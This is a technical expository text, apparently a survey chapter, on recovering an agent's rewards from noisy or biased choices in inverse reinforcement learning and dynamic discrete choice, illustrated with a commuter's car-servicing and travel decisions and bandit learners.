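Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the missing numbers are the values of the states. The log of a choice probability π(a | s) equals λ(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and rearranging gives

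r(s, a) = (1/λ) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The learner knows the first term from the agent's behaviour, but V could be any function of the state. Suppose the learner picks a value for every state and uses the formula to compute the rewards. Then Q(s, a) equals (1/λ) log π(a | s) + V(s), which gives exactly the observed choice probabilities and the chosen values. So each choice of V gives one reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly, and no other reward functions explain it perfectly.

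Two of these reward functions differ by

Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

where Φ is the difference between their values for each state. Adding such a term is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. In effect, the agent receives Φ for its current state and pays γΦ for the next one. The payment cancels the amount it will receive next period, once it has discounted that amount by γ. Only the very first receipt is left, and the agent can't influence it. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving the same result for the model that economists use.

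The table shows two reward functions for the commuter, to one decimal place. Reward B is reward A after shaping with a potential of 2 for a sound car and 0 for a worn one.

| State and action | Share of choices | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, skip | 90% | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Sound, service | 10% | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Worn, skip | 50% | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Worn, service | 50% | −0.7 | −2.5 |

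Under reward A, the two states have the same value, so only the immediate rewards matter. The rewards for servicing and not servicing differ by 2.2 when the car is sound and by 0 when it is worn. Under reward B, servicing lowers her immediate reward by 4.0 when the car is sound and by 1.8 when it is worn. A sound car is worth 2 more to her than a worn one, or 1.8 after a month's discounting. Subtracting this 1.8 from both figures leaves 2.2 and 0, the same differences as under reward A.

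A perfectly rational commuter's behaviour would reveal even less about her rewards. If she always skipped servicing a sound car and always serviced a worn one, the learner could usually change all four rewards slightly, in any combination, without changing her behaviour. With the noisy commuter, it can change them only in the two directions that shaping allows. The all-zero reward fits any rational policy, but it fits a noisy one only if the agent chooses uniformly at random. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) credit Skalse and colleagues with a general framework for comparing how ambiguous rewards remain for different kinds of agents, including optimal ones.

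### When the missing numbers matter

For some purposes, any reward function that fits will do. Reward A is the logarithm of the commuter's choice probabilities, which is what the formula gives if V is zero everywhere, so a learner can calculate it without knowing the transitions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that this log-policy reward correctly gives the difference in long-run reward between any two policies, provided that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. For a commuter who starts with a sound car, having it serviced every month yields 16.7 less long-run reward than never having it serviced, under both rewards. The log-policy reward also predicts what a noisy agent would do if some of its options disappeared, for example if a hospital restricted the treatments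 its doctors could choose.

Now suppose the garage hires a mechanic whose services never work, so the car is worn the next month whatever the commuter does. Her choice no longer affects the future, and her log-odds equal the gaps in immediate reward. Under reward A, she would still pay to have a worn car serviced half the time, while under reward B she would do so 14% of the time. Having the car serviced every month is now worse than never doing so by 2.2 under reward A and by 20.2 under reward B, and her past behaviour provides no evidence about which reward is right.

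The shaping no longer cancels because reward B still deducts for a sound car that the commuter doesn't get. If the deduction depended on the car's actual condition the next month, it would disappear when the service failed. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result that shaping of this form leaves a rational agent's best policy unchanged in every environment. The learner's difficulty is that it doesn't know whether the commuter's reward depends on the service or on its result.

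Economists often want to know how people would respond to a change that has never happened. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data contain little information about the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, would make most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions. Such a prediction can depend on the assumptions used to fill in values that the data don't determine.

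The gamble on an unknown reward θ, which a learner could judge only after watching a Boltzmann agent, comes from Chan and colleagues' more general proof about transfer. They construct N such gambles, and a learner can act optimally in all of them only if it knows exactly which of N values θ has.

Shaping doesn't undermine the proof because the learner already knows every reward except θ. In the original environment, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of θ, and the other leads to a state that gives a reward of −1. Both states offer the same choices afterwards, so the log-odds of choosing the first action are λ(θ + 1), and a learner who knows λ can solve for θ. A learner who knew none of the rewards in advance could explain the same log-odds with a different θ and a difference in value between the two states.

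### Watching the agent in a second environment

The learner can also resolve the ambiguity by watching the commuter with the bad mechanic. If she services a worn car 14% of the time, a service must lower her immediate reward by 1.8. With the old mechanic, servicing a worn car was exactly as good as skipping, so the discounted gain from having a sound car next month must also be 1.8. Before discounting, a sound car is therefore worth 2 more to her than a worn one. This determines V up to an added constant, and so determines all four rewards up to a constant.

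Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Each environment has its own V, so two environments have 2|S| unknown values. Since the reward must be the same in both, the learner gets |S|·|A| linear equations relating these values. If the environments differ enough, the equations leave only the added constant undetermined.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a checkable condition. For each action in each environment, they form the matrix I − γP, where P holds the transition probabilities for that action in that environment. They place the matrices for the two environments side by side and stack the rows for different actions on top of each other. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For the commuter's two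 mechanics the rank is 3, as required.

Noise greatly helps a learner recover a planner's rewards. Amin and colleagues' learner had to design one task after another to narrow down a rational agent's rewards. For a noisy agent, exact choice probabilities in two sufficiently different environments are enough, even if the learner chose neither environment.

A learner can also recover the rewards from two agents with different discount factors, if the agents have the same rewards and the same λ. An agent that ignored the future would reveal the immediate rewards, and a more patient agent would then reveal the values of the states. Rolland and colleagues show that this works when the actions lead to sufficiently different states. But the learner has to know both discount factors and that the two agents have the same rewards.

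A single agent may be enough if its rewards stay the same over time and its task ends on a known date. Suppose the commuter will scrap the car at the end of the year and get nothing for it. Her log-odds in the last month reveal the immediate rewards, and her choices in earlier months reveal the value of a sound car. Cao and colleagues prove that this works if the agent can reach every state after the same number of steps and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

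In practice, two environments may satisfy the rank condition and still be too similar for a learner to estimate the payoffs accurately. If the new mechanic's services failed only 5% of the time, an error in the estimated log-odds would distort the estimated value of a sound car roughly twenty times as much as if they always failed. Rolland and colleagues also warn that a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so a learner that computes the rank from estimates may be wrong about whether the condition holds.

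Rolland and colleagues prove that when a situation includes an exogenous variable, which is one the agent can't affect, some ambiguity remains however many environments the learner sees. The weather is such a variable, and the commuter's dislike of rain would affect her choices only if she could avoid the rain, for instance by moving to a drier city. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward that fits two agents leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even though the learner hasn't identified the true reward.

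### Fixing the reward by assumption

Economists developed the same model separately, starting from an agent whose payoffs vary randomly, and call it dynamic discrete choice. A standard example is John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. Rust's method solves the agent's whole planning problem again for every candidate reward. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed how to avoid this by using the fact that choice probabilities determine the differences in long-run value. With Gumbel shifts, these differences are the log-odds divided by λ.

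To separate immediate rewards from future value, Magnac and Thesmar assume that the analyst knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In the bus example, the anchor is replacing the engine. Suppose the learner assumes that a service has a reward of 0 whether the commuter's car is sound or worn. Servicing leads to a sound car in both cases, so its long-run value is also the same in both. The learner can then calculate the difference in value between the two states from how often she services the car in each, which gives log(0.5/0.1), or 1.6. The rewards for skipping are then 3.6 with a sound car and 1.4 with a worn one.

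The choice of anchor can change predictions about a new environment, although Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction". That description holds for behaviour in the original environment, because some reward with the assumed property always fits. With the bad mechanic, the learner predicts that the commuter will service a worn car 19% of the time if it sets the reward for a service to 0, and 63% of the time if it sets the reward for skipping to 0. The learner therefore needs a real reason for its choice, such as knowing that a service costs the same whatever the condition of the car. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more flexible assumption, in which the learner knows only an average of the rewards in each state, but it still has to get this knowledge from somewhere.

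Machine learning researchers have often assumed instead that the reward depends only on the state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, for example, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a computer's imitation, and uses the classifier's output to improve the imitation. Kang shows that if the training succeeds perfectly, the classifier has learned only the log-policy, which the learner could have estimated by counting choices. Recovering the true reward from the log-policy requires that the reward depend only on the state, that the transitions be deterministic, and that the states be sufficiently connected.

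The learner can sometimes test the assumption that reward depends only on the state, and for the commuter this assumption fails. Each action leads to the same condition next month whether her car is sound or worn now. If her reward depended only on the car's condition, her log-odds would therefore be the same in both states, but they are 2.2 and 0.

### How much data a planner's rewards require

Rare actions are an even bigger problem with planners, because gaps in long-run value can be much larger than gaps in immediate reward. If an irreversible mistake reduces an agent's reward by 1 unit every month and γ is 0.9, the total discounted loss is 10. If λ is 7.6, the odds against the agent making that mistake are exp(76) to 1, or about 10³³ to 1, so the learner would never see it.

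Belomestny and colleagues study how fast a learner's error falls when the state is a set of continuous quantities, such as a car's age and mileage. Out of all the reward functions that fit, they aim for the one with the smallest average square over the situations that the agent encounters. After N observations, the average squared error of their estimate is of the order of

N^(−2b/(2b + d))

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of quantities that describe the state, and b measures how smoothly long-run values change with them. With b = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as many observations if d is 1 and about 11 times as many if d is 10. They prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case, even if the learner knows the potential. The formula leaves out a factor that depends on the largest gap in long-run value, which determines how rare the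 rarest action can be.

The learner can do better if it knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their result doesn't require the agent to visit every state. But they measure error mainly in the directions that affect behaviour, so the result doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by shaping.

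Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time. The agent's behaviour then leaves one number per state undetermined at every time step. Among the reward functions that explain the behaviour, they choose the one with the fewest changes. In simulations, an agent moved around a grid of 25 cells for 50 steps, and its rewards changed five times. Given the exact policy, the method found every change. Working from demonstrations instead, it needed eight million to do as well, and with 200,000 it found about one change on average.

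They also tested a related method, which assumes that a few unknown features account for the rewards at all times. They gave it the agent's exact policy, then changed the grid by adding either walls or cells where the agent tended to get stuck. The recovered rewards predicted the agent's new behaviour almost as well as the true rewards did. Two older methods did worse, though one was at a disadvantage because it assumed the rewards never changed. In the grid with added walls, the rewards from both older methods gave worse predictions than assuming the agent would keep its old policy.

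## Do systematic biases and the errors of learners carry information too?

A quantal responder values every option correctly but sometimes picks a worse one. Many other errors are systematic. For example, a driver who plans only a moment ahead makes the same mistake whenever she meets the same situation, so counting her mistakes gives no useful log-odds. A learner can still learn about her payoffs from these mistakes if they depend on what she wants.

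Besides their proof about noisy agents, Chan and colleagues ran simulations with biased ones. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state to a perfectly rational planner:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The expression after max_a is an action's long-run value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this calculation.

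| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The agent chooses by quantal response instead of always taking the maximum |
| Illusion of control | It raises each transition probability to the power n and rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | It multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales |
| Prospect bias | It replaces a gain r by log(1 + r), and a loss by −c times the same logarithm |
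| Extremal | It cares about the largest single reward instead of the sum |
| Myopic discounting | It uses a lower γ |
| Short horizon | It looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | It discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

For example, an optimist with ω = 3.16 would treat a 20% chance of an outcome as an 85% chance if that outcome were worth 1 more than the alternative.

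Chan and colleagues tried these agents in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had 10 states and 2 actions, and each action led to one of two states at random. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated agent acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner was given the type and strength of the bias and calculated the exact probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

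Every type of bias except prospect bias did better than the rational agent at some setting, and the advantage grew with the number of steps. After 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with λ = 10.

These were the best of many settings, and others, especially the extreme ones, gave the learner less information than rational behaviour did. The label "illusion of control" is also misleading. People with this illusion overestimate their control over events, which corresponds to an n above 1. An agent with n = 0.1 underestimates its control, and treats a 90% probability as if it were 55%. The simulations therefore show that some departures from rationality help a learner, but not that people's typical biases would.

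### Behaviour that varies with the reward

Only the Boltzmann agent randomises. The others reveal only inequalities, as a rational agent does, but different ones. Ten states and two actions allow 1,024 policies, more than enough for each of the 64 rewards to produce a different one. A rational agent often behaves identically under several rewards, and any bias that makes it behave differently under them helps the learner.

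Chan and colleagues found clear examples in a second problem, a frozen lake of five by five cells. The agent slips sideways on 20% of its moves. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and two cells give rewards of between 0 and 4, which makes 25 candidate pairs of rewards. In one version of the lake, a rational agent always takes the detour around the hole to the cell worth 4, whether the other cell is worth 1 or 0. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes to the other cell if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a learner can infer that cell's value from the agent's route.

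In other positions on the ice, a rational agent backs away from a hole whichever cell has the larger reward. The optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can see which reward is larger. The Boltzmann agent's behaviour reveals something about the size of the rewards. If both rise from 1 to 4, a rational agent acts as before, while the Boltzmann agent makes fewer errors because each error now loses more reward.

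The third test was a driving task, in which a car merges into a lane with two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differ only in how much the driver cares about keeping up speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. With a planning horizon of 7 steps, the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing uniformly among the four candidates. The log loss fell to 0.824 with a horizon of 5 and to 0.690 with a horizon of 3.

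The driver with the longest horizon merged between the two cars in much the same way under all four rewards. Drivers with shorter horizons merged there only if they cared little about speed, and otherwise overtook the front car by going off the road. If a learner can tell only these two behaviours apart, the remaining log loss is 0.693 when the four candidate rewards split two and two, and 0.824 when they split one and three. The losses at horizons of 3 and 5 almost exactly match these values, so the whole improvement seems to come from this one visible difference in behaviour.

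A second method, which looks for the most likely reward, also did better with short-sighted drivers. Chan and colleagues measured its accuracy by the cosine similarity between the recovered and true reward weights, which is 1 when the two are proportional. It was 0.999 at a horizon of 3 and 0.350 at a horizon of 7. The search started from the true weights, so these figures are better evidence of the difference between horizons than of the accuracy a learner could achieve in practice. The poor estimate at a horizon of 7 harmed driving less than its low cosine similarity would suggest. On a scale where driving straight on scores 0 and the best possible merge scores 1, a car that followed the reward recovered from the 7-step driver scored 0.86, compared with 0.94 for the 3-step driver.

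### A biased agent and the wrong model

Chan and colleagues then repeated the inference with a learner that treated every agent as Boltzmann-rational with λ = 10. This learner became confident in the wrong reward, and could do worse than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour and kept its prior, the probabilities it started with. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases under the right model.

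In the frozen lake, for example, suppose the agent walks to the lower of two reward cells. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann agent concludes that the reward there is probably not much smaller than the reward in the upper cell. But an agent that looks at most four steps ahead never considers the upper cell, so its walk is no evidence about the upper cell's reward.

A learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a learner that mistook a short horizon for a low γ, or the reverse, could do better. Chan and colleagues suggest that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. They also suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. However, all their agents were simulated and each had only one bias, whereas people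 have a mixture of biases that nobody has fully described.

### Agents that are still learning

Agents also make errors because they don't yet know their own payoffs, as when a newcomer tries out different routes to work. The agent tries to learn which option is best, while an observer who sees her choices but not the resulting payoffs tries to infer those payoffs. Researchers usually study this as a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among several options, each with a random payoff whose average is unknown.

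The observer does not always benefit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who knows only that the agent is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that its average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. An agent that happens to pick the first option at the start and never changes fits this description whether the first option pays 1 and the others pay nothing, or all the options pay the same. The observer sees the same choices in both cases, however long it watches, so it can learn what the agent should choose but not how much better that option is than the others.

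Even an agent that tries every option may reveal only which one looked best to it. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, give the example of an agent that explores and then commits. Out of T choices, it makes roughly the first T^(2/3) at random, then stays with the option that has the highest average payoff so far. With a million choices, it explores for about 10,000. It makes thousands of errors in that time, but would make them just as often if the payoff gaps were ten times as large. Like trembles, these errors carry no information about the payoffs, so an observer can learn about the payoffs only from the option the agent commits to.

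The no-regret assumption is more useful if the observer already knows part of the payoff. In an online advertising auction, a bidder's payoff is the value of the clicks it wins minus the price it pays, and the auctioneer knows the price. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to infer bidders' values by assuming no-regret learning rather than equilibrium. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the approach on 120 people whose values they had assigned. They estimated each person's value as the one that would make that person's regret smallest. The estimates were off by about 23% to 26%, which was at least as accurate as the standard methods. The known prices provide a unit of measurement, much as the task rewards did for the learner of Amin and colleagues.

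Some agents that learn badly still reveal a great deal about their payoffs. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes an old strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, for options that pay either 1 or 0. The agent repeats its last choice if it paid 1 and otherwise switches, so an observer can infer from each choice what the previous one paid. Suppose the newcomer uses this strategy, and her trips go well 90% of the time by train and 50% of the time by bus. On average, she will switch after one in ten of her train trips and half of her bus trips, so the observer can estimate both success rates from how often she switches. She never settles on the train, and keeps taking the bus for about one trip in six.

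To benefit from an agent's learning, an observer has to recognise that the agent is learning. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner, each of which made five choices among four options. One observer knew how the agent learned. Another assumed that the agent already knew the best option and sometimes chose at random. The second observer's estimates were worse than the first's for all five agents, and for three of them they were worse than if it had seen no choices.

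In the same test, five choices by an agent that knew the best option were more informative than five by any of the learners, presumably because the learners were still trying things out. The learners whose choices followed most strictly from their experience were the easiest to learn from. Extra randomness in a learner's exploration tended to make its choices less informative.

### When an agent gives up on an option

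An agent that responds to what it finds will give up on a terrible option sooner than on a mediocre one. Guo and colleagues use this to estimate payoffs, and they also prove a limit on how accurate such estimates can be. Suppose the agent tries a certain inferior option n times on average. Then for any payoffs in the middle of the range from 0 to 1, there are alternative payoffs such that, in one of the two cases, the observer's expected error about this option is at least

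(1/16) · min(1, 1/√n)

The reason is that the option's average payoff can affect the agent's choices only through the n payments the agent received from it. An observer who saw those payments could estimate the average payoff from their mean, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. An observer who sees only the choices has less information. The limit applies however the agent learns, even if the observer knows its method.

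Counting how often an agent tries each option gives only a rough estimate of the gaps between payoffs. Efficient learning methods try an option about log(T)/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between its payoff and the best one, so an option tried a quarter as often should have about twice the gap. But this relationship holds only up to a constant factor that varies between options. Guo and colleagues show that an estimate based on it keeps a sizeable error however long the record is.

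They look instead at when the agent stops. In a method called successive elimination, the agent tries all its remaining options in turn and keeps a running average for each. After t tries of each option, it allows every average a margin of error of

√(2 log T / t)

and it drops an option for good once the option's average is more than two margins below the best. When this happens, the gap between the averages must be close to two margins, since one round earlier it was still too small. The observer sees when the agent drops the option and can calculate the margin.

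Suppose the agent makes 10,000 choices in total. If it drops an option after 460 tries, the gap is about 0.4, and if it drops it after 1,842 tries, the gap is about 0.2. These estimates are not exact, because the agent's averages differ from the true payoffs by chance. If each try pays 0 or 1, their standard error is about 8% of the gap in both cases.

Guo and colleagues also study a method called upper confidence bounds, in which the agent adds the margin to each option's average and always picks the option with the highest total. The margin depends on how often the agent has tried that option. When the agent switches from an option back to its favourite, the two totals must be nearly equal, so the gap between the averages is about the difference between the margins. For example, if the agent has tried its favourite 9,000 times and another option 400 times, the margins are about 0.05 and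 0.21, which implies a gap of about 0.17.

Both estimators come within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical limit, so an observer who never sees a reward can do nearly as well as one who sees them all. The observer does need to know the agent's method and the formula for the margins. Without the constants in that formula, the observer can recover the gaps only up to a common scale, as with a quantal responder whose λ is unknown.

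The observer learns least from the agents that learn most efficiently. An efficient agent tries an inferior option only about log T times in T choices, so the observer's error shrinks very slowly as the record gets longer. In the elimination example, reducing the error from 8% of the gap to 4% would take 10^16 choices instead of 10,000. An agent that uses wider margins explores more, which improves the observer's estimates but loses the agent more payoff. With two options, the observer's error is of the order of √(Δ/R), where R is the total payoff the agent loses by not always choosing the best option. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, the squared error fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/R.

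They also applied the method to a search for the best way to charge a battery, with lifetimes based on real experiments and physical simulations. An algorithm repeatedly tested 20 charging methods to find the one that made batteries last longest. The observer could estimate the lifetimes under the other methods from the order of the tests alone, and its estimates improved as the record grew. An engineer who had a log of somebody else's tests without the results might use this to learn more from those experiments without repeating them.

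Other researchers have applied the idea to agents that plan ahead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees an agent's successive policies and looks for the reward that explains each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only the agent's behaviour, but assumes the observer knows how far the agent adjusts its policy at each update. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind needed many demonstrations and had no guarantees for a finite amount of data.

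Sometimes an agent's learning only makes its payoffs harder to recover. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses by quantal response to its current beliefs, which gradually become accurate. The observer knows λ, counts all the choices from the beginning, and applies the log-odds formula as if the agent had never been learning. The early choices reflect mistaken beliefs, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. If the average error in the agent's beliefs falls as 1/√t after t choices, so does the observer's error, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound on the observer's error also contains the reciprocal of the probability of the rarest choice, so large payoff gaps are as hard to measure as before. The cardinal information here comes from the noise that remains after the agent has finished learning.

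### What the agent believes

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the payoff gaps that the agent believes in at the time, which may differ from the true ones. If the newcomer's first few bus trips were unusually slow, her choices reflect her low opinion of the bus, and their observer recovers that opinion.

They study agents that randomise. The best-known method of this type is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given what the agent has seen so far. These probabilities have no simple formula, so Petriconi and colleagues work with a family of approximations in which the agent picks option a with probability

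q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a)

Here μ_a is the agent's estimate of the option's payoff, and σ_a is the agent's uncertainty about that estimate. v is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who knows the probabilities can run the curve backwards to get (μ_a − κ)/σ_a. It can also work out σ_a, because the agent's uncertainty depends on how often it has tried the option and not on what it received. (This assumes Gaussian payoffs, and that the observer knows how variable they are and how uncertain the agent was at the start.) Multiplying by σ_a and subtracting one option from another removes κ:

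μ_b − μ_a = σ_b v⁻¹(q_b) − σ_a v⁻¹(q_a)

Suppose v is the cumulative normal curve, and the newcomer takes the train with probability 90% and the bus with probability 10%. Then v⁻¹ is 1.28 for the train and −1.28 for the bus. If her uncertainty is 0.1 about the train and 0.2 about the bus, she believes the train is better by 0.128 + 0.256, or about 0.38. If more experience had halved her uncertainties, the same choice probabilities would imply a gap of only 0.19. The payoff gap implied by a given error rate therefore depends on how much a learning agent has already seen, whereas it is always the same for a quantal responder with a fixed λ.

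The inversion becomes unstable as the agent settles on one option, because v⁻¹ gets steeper without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. An error of half a percentage point in the observer's estimate changes v⁻¹ by about 0.013 if the true probability is 50%, but by about 0.2 if it is 1%. Once the agent has almost stopped choosing an option, very different beliefs about it lead to nearly the same behaviour.

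Petriconi and colleagues therefore use a choice only if the agent picked something other than its favourite and both options had at least a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer usable choices, and an agent that has settled on one option provides none. Their guarantee covers the total error on usable choices divided by the number of all choices. This average shrinks partly because fewer and fewer choices are usable. In their simulations, the error per usable choice levelled off while the overall average kept falling.

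The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, which change as the agent learns. This is easier if the agent updates its beliefs only after each batch of choices, since the observer can then count how often each option is chosen within a batch. With four options and 20,000 choices, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within about nine percentage points of the truth for batches of 500, and within about four for batches of 2,000. However, larger batches slow the agent's learning.

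Petriconi and colleagues prove that their observer doesn't need to know the agent's exact method, because the error stays limited if the agent's beliefs and choice probabilities are close to those of the model. They tested this on Thompson sampling and two other methods, but gave the observer the exact choice probabilities, which no real observer would have.

An observer needs the believed gaps to predict the agent's next choice. To treat them as the true payoff gaps, the observer must also assume that the agent has tried each option often enough. If the newcomer gives up on the bus after three unlucky trips, she never finds out that she was wrong, and the observer can't find out from her later choices either.

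### Experts with a known shortfall

These methods all require a model of how the agent errs. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, instead assume that the observer knows a limit on how much reward the errors lose. The observer watches one optimal agent and several suboptimal ones, all with the same reward function. For each suboptimal agent, it knows ξ, the most that the agent's long-run reward can fall short of the best possible. Their example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and young talents.

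Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and one commuter chooses perfectly and always takes the train, while a neighbour with the same payoffs always takes the bus. The first commuter's choices show that the train is at least as good as the bus, so the gap between the two payoffs could be anything from 0 to 1. If the observer also knows that the neighbour loses at most 0.1 per trip on average, the gap must be between 0 and 0.1. The limit is looser if the neighbour makes the mistake less often. For example, if he takes the bus on only one trip in five and his average loss has the same limit, the gap could be as large as 0.5.

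In general, the observer can calculate an upper limit on how bad an action is by dividing ξ by how often the suboptimal agent takes it. This helps only if that agent behaves differently from the optimal one and still does nearly as well. The observer can't rule out any additional rewards by watching a second professional who drives exactly like the first, or a beginner whose losses might be enormous. The limit is valid whatever causes the errors, so even trembles can help.

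Poiani and colleagues also prove that adding suboptimal agents to the optimal one never reduces the number of observations the observer needs, and that in some cases the number grows at least in proportion to 1/π, where π is the smallest probability with which the suboptimal agents take their actions. When those agents are close enough to optimal, sampling every state and action equally often is about as efficient as any method can be.

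The cardinal information in this method comes from ξ, which is an amount of reward. A racing team might be able to work out ξ from lap times, but an observer who sees only choices cannot calculate how much reward a mistake loses without already knowing the payoffs.

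## What if the learner does not know how the agent errs?

When the commuter takes the train over the bus 90% of the time, the log-odds of her choosing the train are 2.2, whatever causes her errors. Converting those log-odds into a payoff gap requires a noise model, and so far we have usually assumed that the learner has the right one. A learner who has to guess the model may be unsure only of the scale of her payoffs, or may be unable to tell what she likes from what she dislikes.

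### An unknown λ

If the learner is sure that the commuter follows the quantal response formula but doesn't know her λ, it can recover only λ times each payoff gap. As long as λ stays the same, this is enough to predict her choices, including those between gambles over the same options. It is also enough to predict what a perfectly rational agent with her payoffs would choose, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number never changes which option is best.

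Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that even when the agent plans ahead, a learner who assumes the wrong λ gets every reward wrong by the same factor but still ranks all policies correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to agents whose λ depends on their reward function, for example because those with more at stake concentrate harder.

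But if λ varies from one choice to another, the learner can't even compare two gaps for the same agent. The commuter might pick A over B 69% of the time because she is always rushed when she makes that choice, and C over D 90% of the time because she has time to think. The payoff gap between A and B could then be the same as the gap between C and D.

It is also hard to compare how much different people care. If her neighbour's log-odds for the train over the bus are 1.1, he may care half as much as she does, or he may care equally and pay less attention. A learner can't tell from their choices which of them should get the last seat on the train.

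The learner also cannot predict what happens when the noise changes by an unknown amount. If a journey-planning app doubled the commuter's λ, her probability of taking the train would rise from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 98.8% (81 to 1). The learner could predict this without knowing either value of λ, but only if it knew that λ had doubled.

Pooling people's choices causes a different kind of error. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) cites a 2011 result by Golman that a group of logit choosers with different λs does not behave like a single logit chooser. For example, if half of a group has a λ of 2 and the other half a λ of 16, the group chooses the better option 69% of the time when the payoff gap is 0.1, and 87% of the time when it is 0.5. The log-odds are 0.80 and 1.86, so a learner who treated the group as a single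 logit chooser would conclude that the second gap is 2.3 times the first, when it is actually five times as large.

### An unknown shape

If the learner doesn't know the shape of the noise, the ratio it infers between two payoff gaps also depends on the shape it assumes. The table shows how much larger a second gap is than one at which the agent makes the better choice 69% of the time, under three assumptions about the difference between the random shifts in the two payoffs. With uniform errors, every difference up to some maximum is equally likely. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that the probability of the better choice then rises in a straight line with the gap.

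| Assumed noise | Second gap at 90% | Second gap at 99% | Second gap at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.75 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Gaussian (probit) | 2.58 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Uniform | 2.11 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The three assumptions roughly agree when errors are common but diverge when errors are rare, so the learner's estimates of large payoff gaps depend most on which assumption it makes.

The data can help the learner choose between these shapes, but slowly. If the commuter takes the train over the bus 69% of the time and the bus over walking 90% of the time, she will take the train over walking 95.2% of the time under logit, 96.2% under probit and always under uniform errors. Choosing to walk over taking the train even once would rule out the uniform model. Telling logit from probit would take about 1,700 choices between the train and walking, even if the learner knew the other two frequencies exactly.

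All three shapes assume that the noise is the same size whatever is at stake. Goeree and colleagues doubt this, because a 25-cent mistake is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. They discuss an alternative in which the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the ratio of their payoffs. Such an agent makes mistakes as often when choosing between $100 and $200 as when choosing between $1 and $2, so a learner using the logit formula would infer that the $100 gap and the $1 gap were equal.

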